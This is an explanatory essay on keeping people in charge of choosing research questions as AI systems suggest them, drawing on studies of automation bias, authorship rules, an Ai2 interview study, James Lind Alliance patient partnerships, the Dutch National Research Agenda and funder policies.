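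In a test with 95 AI researchers, this method made suggestions less repetitive with very little apparent loss of fit. Compared with giving everyone their best match, it reduced the average similarity between each suggestion and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608 and kept 99.9% of the average fit. A language model judged the fit and nobody carried out the projects, so the test does not show that the field would have learned more.

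A system that varied its suggestions could divide the work better than people do. It could send eight teams to question A and two to question B, while ten people choosing separately might all pick A. Human researchers also follow fashions and may all have read the same textbooks. A capable system might be better at estimating when adding another team to A would no longer help.

Even varied suggestions can share a blind spot. If a system has almost no data about farms, it could give 20 laboratories 20 different questions about hospitals. Khosrowi worries that a few dominant systems could undo some of the progress many sciences have made in bringing in researchers with different backgrounds. A laboratory head who grew up on a farm may see a question that her colleagues miss, but her background helps less if she takes her questions from the same system as they do.

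Several weaker choosers can therefore cover more than one strong chooser. Suppose an AI system overlooks an important question 10% of the time. Three other choosers each overlook it 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons. All three will miss it only

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or 2.7%, of the time. If they all missed it for the same reason, the figure would be 30%, and the field would do better to rely on the AI system.

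This is a good argument for having different choosers, but they need not be human. They could be AI systems from different developers, or copies of one system with different data and instructions, as long as they overlooked different questions. Systems that learned from much the same papers may not differ enough, and for now people who work on farms or in hospitals probably notice things those papers leave out. That is a reason to let such people choose some of the questions, but not to give them the final say over all of them. If a second AI system found the same neglected questions as these people, a funder that cared only about range could use it instead.

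## What it takes for people to keep the choice in practice

A country could decide that people must choose its research questions and still leave nearly all the choosing to AI. In the resistant infections case, the law might require an agency official to approve every question. Suppose she receives 20 questions at four o'clock, each with the system's recommendation, and the money has to go out at five. She will probably approve them all. Her choice would be nominal, meaning that she had no real chance to assess, reject or replace the questions.

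### How approval turns into a formality

People can lose the choice without anyone planning it. It can start with a convenient ranked list of research questions. Once people have seen a suggested answer, their own answers tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias is the related habit of following a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where someone can check the answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which AI advice improved people's performance overall, but automation bias "in its purest form" occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to tell. Time pressure did seem to make the bias more severe, because performance fell further than the lack of time alone would explain.

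Other results are more worrying. Heidari and Mohseni cite a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 82% to 46% even among the most experienced.

An agency could measure how much an AI system's ranking of research questions influences its officials. It could show the ranking to half its panels and give the other half the same questions in random order. If panels with the ranking picked eight of the system's top ten on average, and panels without it picked five, the ranking would account for about three of the picks. Those three might still be good questions. There is no agreed list of good research questions to check against, so nobody can count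 how often officials accept a bad one.

People are better able to choose what to do next if they already have a view when they consult the AI. Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* describes how the neuroscientist Stephen Francis uses Anthropic's research assistant. The assistant lists possible next steps for his analysis, and he says the list very often includes the three he was thinking of, plus a couple he wasn't. Because he starts with his own three, he can see what the tool added and what it left out. A student who opens the tool before thinking about the problem can't make that comparison.

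Even people with views of their own can have too much to read. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* quotes a computational biologist who expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight. Suppose the agency's system produces 2,000 proposals and the staff have time to read 200. The system picks those 200, and the staff choose 20 of them to fund. The system has then made 1,800 of the 1,980 rejections, even though the staff made the final decision.

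The staff could guard against this by reading a random sample of the rejected proposals. If 5% of the rejected proposals were better than some of those on the shortlist, a sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 40 would have an 87% chance. Reading 40 would take a fifth of the staff's hours, which seems worthwhile to find out whether the shortlist is any good.

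Asking people for more approvals can weaken their control over what gets researched. In the trade magazine GEN, Le Cong of Stanford University recommends telling laboratory agents that any action not stated in the protocol needs human approval. This is sensible for an agent that edits genes. But reviewing 100 requests a day at three minutes each takes five hours, and the two or three that change the direction of the research may look much like the rest.

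Judging questions is also a skill that people learn by practising. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which AI help with learning a new programming library left people worse at understanding and debugging code later, without saving them significant time. This is only indirect evidence, since choosing a research question is very different from learning a library. Still, after 15 years of picking from the system's shortlists, an official with full power to reject a question may have no idea what to replace it with.

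Taking time to choose research questions puts a laboratory at a disadvantage when its rivals don't. If one laboratory spends three months a year arguing about what to study next, and another accepts the AI system's first suggestion, the second may publish four papers for every three from the first. A grant panel that counts papers will reward the second laboratory. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) describes several such pressures, including "publish or perish" incentives and funders that favour AI research while money for other research is under threat. Both laboratories might prefer to take their time, but either would risk losing grants if it did so alone.

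### The test of human direction

Heidari and Mohseni propose that a named researcher should be accountable for each research question. She must endorse it for reasons she can state and have real authority to reject what an AI proposes. She does not have to think of the question herself, and she may look at the AI's ranking.

The test checks accountability because nobody can check what a researcher does in private, such as whether she formed an opinion before asking an AI or simply took the hypothesis it ranked first. If AI were as good as Heidari and Mohseni assume, she would also be strongly tempted to use it, and a ban that nobody could enforce would mostly hold back honest researchers. Heidari and Mohseni would therefore limit rules about process to courses, examinations and supervised training, where a supervisor can watch. Elsewhere, they would judge researchers by whether they can answer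 for their work in settings where people already question them, such as grant panels and job talks.

Asking people to give reasons for their choice of question is a weak check by itself, because the AI system can supply the reasons. A laboratory head could learn the system's case for a question in ten minutes and repeat it to a panel. The panel would learn more by asking what her second choice was and what would have made her prefer it. She could prepare for that too, but preparing would involve much of the thinking that the check is meant to protect.

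Whether an official uses her authority to reject proposals is easier to check over time. Suppose a careful reader would reject one in 20 of the system's proposals. An official who reads them carefully would still approve 20 in a row more than a third of the time, so a run of that length is no cause for concern. She would approve 100 in a row less than 1% of the time. An agency that saw such a run could ask whether the proposals were unusually good or whether she had stopped reading. It could also add a few weak proposals to see whether she noticed, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to luggage scans.

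Blame can also push officials toward accepting the system's proposals. An official who rejects a proposal is responsible if her own choice fails, but if she accepts it and it fails, she can blame the system. Heidari and Mohseni ask people to give reasons when they adopt a proposal and to be open when they override one, which should reduce this imbalance somewhat. But an agency could easily end up requiring a two-page explanation for each rejection and only a tick for each approval, and its staff would soon learn that approving is less trouble.

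Who has to answer for a choice depends on its level. Putting hospitals before farms is a decision about goals, so the head of the agency should answer to the public for it. The laboratory head should answer to other biologists for choosing to study a particular piece of DNA. Heidari and Mohseni want the public and researchers to make some decisions together. For example, researchers can work out how many patients a trial would need to be 95% sure of detecting a rare side effect, but patients have a stake in whether 95% is enough. Neither group may pass its part of the decision to AI, even under the exception for urgent needs.

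### Which choices are routine?

Heidari and Mohseni would delegate many routine choices to AI, but they do not say which choices of research question are routine. Their clearest examples of delegation involve carrying out research, such as searching a well-organised literature for a review or checking that results reproduce.

Their treatment of drug candidates seems too strict. They write that there may be thousands to test, and that choosing among the possible questions is a judgment about what people care about. But it is mainly a question of fact which of 5,000 compounds is most likely to kill a bacterium. A person who insisted on picking the compounds herself would cause delay and probably make some mistakes. She would have a better reason to step in if the system tended to pick compounds that are too expensive for most hospitals.

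Ai2, a non-profit institute that builds open AI models, describes two ways AI can help with research. It can take over tedious work that people already know how to do, which is relatively easy to describe and check. It can also suggest an unexpected mechanism or experiment, but finding out whether the idea holds up may take further analysis and replication. Whether a choice is safe to delegate therefore depends partly on how soon someone would notice a bad one, whether people have agreed on the aim, and how much harm a mistake would do.

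| Choice | Could AI make it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which 200 of 5,000 compounds to test first | Yes | People agree on the aim, and the tests soon expose a poor selection |
| Which of two cheap experiments to run next | Usually | A mistake costs a few days |
| Which question will fill a researcher's next two years | It could propose, but a researcher should choose | A mistake may take years to notice |
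| Whether to put hospitals or farms first | It could set out the likely results, but people should choose | Different people benefit |

Even if nobody needs to approve each selection in the first row, someone should look at different laboratories' selections together from time to time, because many laboratories may use the same system.

### Does the question have to come from a person?

Heidari and Mohseni's test allows a researcher to take every question from an AI, as long as she can defend each one and could have refused it. *AI and authorship* (Branas and Levine, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It argues that human control must go beyond "final approval to a process largely directed by machines", and that authors should construct and own their paper's research question.

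They sort uses of AI into allowable and nonallowable. The allowable uses include searching and reviewing the literature, finding gaps in it, generating hypotheses, helping with research design, and writing code. The nonallowable uses include coming up with the first idea for the research, defining its original objective, "seeding research questions", judging how useful the research would be to people, and drawing the final conclusions. Authors would have to disclose which generative AI tool and version they had used, when, and for what.

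The rule that an AI may find gaps in the literature but not seed research questions is hard to apply, because a gap often implies a question. For example, an AI that reports that nobody has measured how a piece of DNA spreads between bacteria on farms has found a gap, but if it asks how that DNA spreads on farms, it has arguably seeded a research question. A researcher could therefore stay within the rules by rewording her request.

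Branas and Levine are also trying to control where research ideas come from, which journals can't observe. A journal has to rely on authors to disclose whether an idea came from AI. Branas and Levine suggest that hidden use of generative AI could be grounds for rejecting or retracting a paper. But He and Bu, whom they cite, report in the title of their paper that journals' AI policies have failed to curb the surge in AI-assisted writing. A rule about where ideas come from would probably be even harder to enforce.

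The main reason given for the rule is that machines reuse what they learned in training, so questions that start with machines could become more and more derivative. This may describe current systems well, but it is a claim about quality that a better system could prove wrong, and the test of human direction does not depend on it.

Branas and Levine identify a weakness in letting people choose from a machine's list of research questions. A researcher who turns down 19 of the system's 20 questions has exercised her authority, but she still studies a question the system generated. If a whole field works this way for ten years, its researchers will rarely consider questions the system doesn't generate.

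A less demanding rule could keep much of the benefit. Before using the AI, a laboratory could write down and date three questions of its own. It could then ask the AI for 20 more and choose from all 23. Someone could still cheat by consulting the AI first, but the rule would take an afternoon to follow, keep people in practice, and leave a record of how often the laboratory abandoned its own ideas. The funder should not punish a laboratory for abandoning them, since the AI's questions may be better.

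There is more agreement about who is responsible. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argue that AI agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. Branas and Levine also hold human authors accountable for everything they submit. People are then fully responsible for the questions they publish, even if they barely thought about them.

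### What 17 scientists want to keep

Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published on 25 November 2026. The institute asked them where they would welcome help from agents, what could go wrong, and what safeguards they would need.

Many researchers wanted agents to take over slow work such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures, which would leave them more time for fieldwork, mentoring or new ideas. Their conditions for trusting an agent concerned validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Besides a correct answer, they might need to know which sources the agent had left out, whether it had followed the method they asked for, and which files it had opened.

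The scientists in Ai2's study did not agree on where to limit AI's role in research. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in having it write routine descriptions of methods and results. Ai2 also describes an early-career biologist who deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills to pass on to future students. The group was divided between excitement about faster progress and what Ai2 calls existential concern about the role of human scientists.

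A political scientist said that restrictions on what AI systems may discuss could obstruct research on political violence or human rights abuses. A researcher in that field might pass every part of Heidari and Mohseni's test and still drop a question because the restrictions keep her AI tools from working on it. The company that wrote the restrictions would then have influenced her choice of questions, even though it proposed none.

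These interviews can show what scientists worry about, but not how many share those worries. EconoTimes notes that Ai2 called the study exploratory and not a survey of scientific opinion. The scientists came from a network built through Ai2's earlier survey work, and Ai2 makes scientific AI tools itself. Ai2 concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on. It did not ask patients or farmers, who might also want a say.

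### Patients and clinicians: the James Lind Alliance

People outside research have already helped set research agendas. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2004, forms partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports over 200 of these partnerships.

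According to *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders*, the initiative responded to a marked mismatch between the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted tested and those that researchers were testing. Sally Crowe and colleagues measured the mismatch across 14 partnerships in 2015. Drugs, vaccines and similar products made up 18% of the treatments that the partnerships wanted researchers to study, 37% of those in non-commercial British trials and 86% of those in commercial ones. Patients and clinicians were much more interested in treatments such as physiotherapy, surgery and psychological support.

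*Reflections on the James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* (Drury, Brown and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually frank account of one partnership, on heart defects people are born with.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Proposal, June 2020 | Two groups had overlapping ideas, and the organisers chose the broader one, covering all care and not just surgery |
| Steering group, from March 2021 | Seventeen patients, parents, clinicians and others met online every four to six weeks |
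| First survey | 524 people responded, including 247 parents and 133 patients, and sent in 1,060 valid questions |
| Merging | Over many weeks, the group combined similar questions into 59 about children and pregnancy and 49 about adults |
| Evidence check | The organisers looked for questions that existing research had already answered |
| Second surveys | 250 people ranked the questions about children and 252 ranked those about adults |
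| Workshops, June 2022 | Two separate groups met on consecutive days, and each agreed on a list of ten priorities |

The main costs were about £60,500, including £42,000 for staff. A retail entrepreneur whose relative had the condition gave the money. Patients and clinicians chose the questions, but the donor's family history was part of the reason these patients got to choose.

Choices about the procedure had a large effect on the result. The organisers expected parents to outnumber adult patients, so they made a separate list for adults. Four of its ten priorities were specific to adults, such as pregnancy and heart failure, and Drury and colleagues think that most or all of these might not have made a single combined list. But the split may also have disadvantaged questions about moving from children's to adult services, which made neither list even though families and clinicians cared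 about them.

The steering group had also decided to leave out the causes of heart defects, to concentrate on research that might help patients within ten years. Although this was stated in the survey, people sent in 129 questions about causes, most of them from parents, and none of these questions could reach the final lists.

The partnership tried hard to include South Asian and Black families, because severe heart defects are about twice as common among their children as among white children in the UK. It translated the survey into four South Asian languages and put posters in mosques, and the project's leader appeared on a Muslim television channel. Nobody completed a translated survey, and no one of Asian or Black heritage responded in the week after the broadcast. Of the 387 patients, parents and other relatives who answered the first survey, 17 identified as Asian and two as Black.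 Approaching families in person at clinics was the only method that seemed to help. The steering group had no nurses, which Drury and colleagues call an oversight.

### Did anyone fund the questions?

In the two years after publication, other papers cited the heart priorities 15 times. The organisers also used the lists to win support for a research network across the UK and Ireland, with a launch workshop planned for May 2025. Drury and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the effect on patients or their care.

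Researchers have a clearer way to turn a list into a study in the UK than in many places, because the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funder, has a standing call for proposals that address the partnerships' priorities. Even so, the lists' influence on what researchers do varies considerably, according to the University of Oxford's *How effective are efforts to involve patients and the public*.

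In 2015, a network of researchers in children's emergency medicine in the UK and Ireland chose its research priorities from 60 questions submitted by its members. No patients or families took part. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that researchers have since addressed most of those priorities in studies across several hospitals.

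One explanation is that the people who wrote the 2015 list would also do the research. They may also have chosen questions they already planned to study, in which case the list predicted their work more than it changed it. Patients, by contrast, can agree on ten excellent questions and then have to wait for someone else to take an interest. They have a real choice only if their list has funding or if researchers have promised beforehand to take it seriously.

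### The Dutch National Research Agenda

The Netherlands tried something much larger. In 2015, a coalition of universities, research organisations and employers invited the whole country to send in questions for science. Individuals, companies and other organisations submitted about 11,700. The agenda then took shape in stages:

1. Juries of experts assessed the submissions and grouped those that were related.
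2. The organisers turned the groups into 140 broad questions.
3. They then drew up 25 "routes" through these questions, each covering a theme on which different fields could work together. The themes ranged from the energy transition to the origin of life.
4. From 2018, the Dutch research council, NWO, ran a funding programme for the agenda. Its budget grew to roughly €130 million a year.

The agenda's funding is its most impressive part. Groups of researchers have won grants for projects under it, often with partners such as hospitals, companies or local authorities. A member of the public who sent in a question could therefore see public money go to the subject. People who contribute to most patients' lists can't count on that.

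But the exercise left little of each person's question. Each of the 140 broad questions stood for more than 80 submissions on average, whereas the heart partnership merged 1,060 questions into 108, or about ten into one. If a farmer asked whether washing his boots between barns would stop resistant bacteria from spreading, his question might end up inside a broad one about infectious disease. A laboratory that had always studied the genetics of bacteria could apply under that heading without changing its plans, and no one would study whether washing boots helps.

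The submitters did not vote on the final 140 questions, and experts decided which projects got the grants. This may have been sensible, since a popular vote could easily have favoured famous diseases over obscure ones. But even without AI, many people can take part and still have only a nominal choice. An open invitation also favours people who hear about it, have an hour to spare and think of their problem as something science could study.

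### Where AI could help, and where it would begin to decide

AI is well suited to sorting submissions. The heart partnership spent many weeks combining 1,060 questions, and staff were its largest cost. A language model could suggest a first grouping in minutes and search the literature for existing answers. If that made a partnership much cheaper, patients whose diseases have less well-connected supporters could afford one.

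Whoever merges the questions, however, decides which differences between them matter, and two groupings can both be correct yet lead to different research. Suppose 40 parents ask why their children fall asleep at school after heart surgery. A system could put these questions under "quality of life" with 200 others, and the workshop would never hear about the sleeping. If the system kept them as a separate question instead, that question might reach the top ten.

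People could keep control of this step with a reasonable amount of work. The organisers could publish which submissions went into each summary question, so that anyone could look up their own and complain. They could also check a random sample of 100 of the 1,060 questions. If none were misplaced, they could be fairly confident that no more than about 3% of the total, or some 30 questions, were. That might be acceptable unless most of the 30 came from the same small group of patients, so it would be wise to check every question of the rarest kinds.

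Removing out-of-scope questions can also hide what people care about. An AI told to remove them would have correctly removed the 129 questions about causes. The human organisers removed them too, but they noticed how many there were, saw that parents cared about the subject, and planned a separate paper on it. An AI could have reported the same pattern if asked to describe what it was removing, so organisers should always ask for that description.

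AI would have done less for the families who did not respond, because nobody used the translations and better ones would have made little difference. Families answered when someone spoke to them at a clinic, so any money AI saved on sorting might be best spent on sending more people to clinics.

If an AI estimated what the missing families would have said and the organisers added those answers to the survey, the families would still have had no part in the decision, even if the estimates were close. The totals would look more representative, and the organisers would have less reason to find the families. An estimate could still be useful as a warning. If the estimated priorities were very different from those in the survey, the organisers would know they needed to keep looking for the missing families.

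### What funders can do

Heidari and Mohseni point out that funders largely decide which questions researchers pursue, and they propose three ways to keep that choice with people.

The simplest measure is an AI-use plan. Many funders already require a data management plan, and they could also ask applicants to state in which phases they will use AI and how they will keep direction of the work. This would make applicants think about who directs the research at least once, but they could fill the plan with reassuring phrases or have an AI write it in seconds. A funder would learn more by asking at the end of the grant which questions the team considered and dropped, who dropped them, and why. It could then interview one team in 20 to give every team some reason to keep honest notes.

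Funders should also manage their portfolios so that a wide range of questions stays open. Suppose a fund has money for 100 projects. The AI system's picks succeed 18% of the time and people's picks 10% of the time. If the fund reserves 15 places for questions that people choose without the system, it can expect

85 × 0.18 + 15 × 0.10 = 16.8

successes instead of 18. For the 1.2 it gives up, it gets staff who stay in practice and some chance of covering what the system overlooks. The reserved places also provide a running comparison between people's choices and the system's. If people's picks kept doing badly even at finding neglected subjects, the fund could reduce the 15 to five. It should probably not go to zero, because it would then have no way of noticing if the system got worse.

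The reserved places would also suit the questions on patients' lists. A partnership could know in advance that the fund would pay for, say, three of its ten priorities, instead of hoping that a researcher takes an interest.

The third proposal is to support open or publicly governed AI models for science. Heidari and Mohseni worry that if scientists rely on AI from only a few companies, the way those companies build it will favour some questions over others. The political scientist who spoke to Ai2 gave an example of this. With a public model, researchers could at least find out who had set a restriction and argue for changing it.

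A ministry that ran a public model could discourage questions about government failures as easily as a company could discourage questions about its products. Researchers would also return to the companies' models if those were clearly better, since few people will accept worse results for the sake of good governance. Public funding might therefore do more good if it also paid for computing time and kept several models available, so that researchers could try another model if one refused their question.

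### Companies outside the system

All three proposals rely on researchers wanting money from public or charitable funders. A company that pays for its own research doesn't have to submit an AI-use plan, keep a broad portfolio or use a public model.

Heidari and Mohseni offer only a standard by which others can judge such companies. A company acts in the spirit of the principle if it releases results openly, with proofs that a computer can check, and pays for other people's efforts to understand them, but not if it releases results faster than anyone can examine them or in a form that no one can reproduce. This gives critics specific grounds for objecting, but the standard mostly concerns understanding, so a company could meet all of it while an AI chose every question.

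Journals could require a named person to take responsibility for the choice of each research question, which would put pressure on companies that want to publish there. Governments could attach the same condition to research contracts or to time on public computers. These requirements would not affect a company that published on its own website and needed no government support, and strict ones might drive more companies to do that.

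Drug companies have less freedom, because they eventually need patients. A company could let an AI system choose all its research questions, but before testing a treatment on people it would still need an ethics committee's approval and volunteers, and the committee or the patients could refuse. But the committee judges whether a proposed trial is acceptable, not whether it is the trial most worth running, and a patient who refuses to join a study of hospital infections can't make the company study farms instead.
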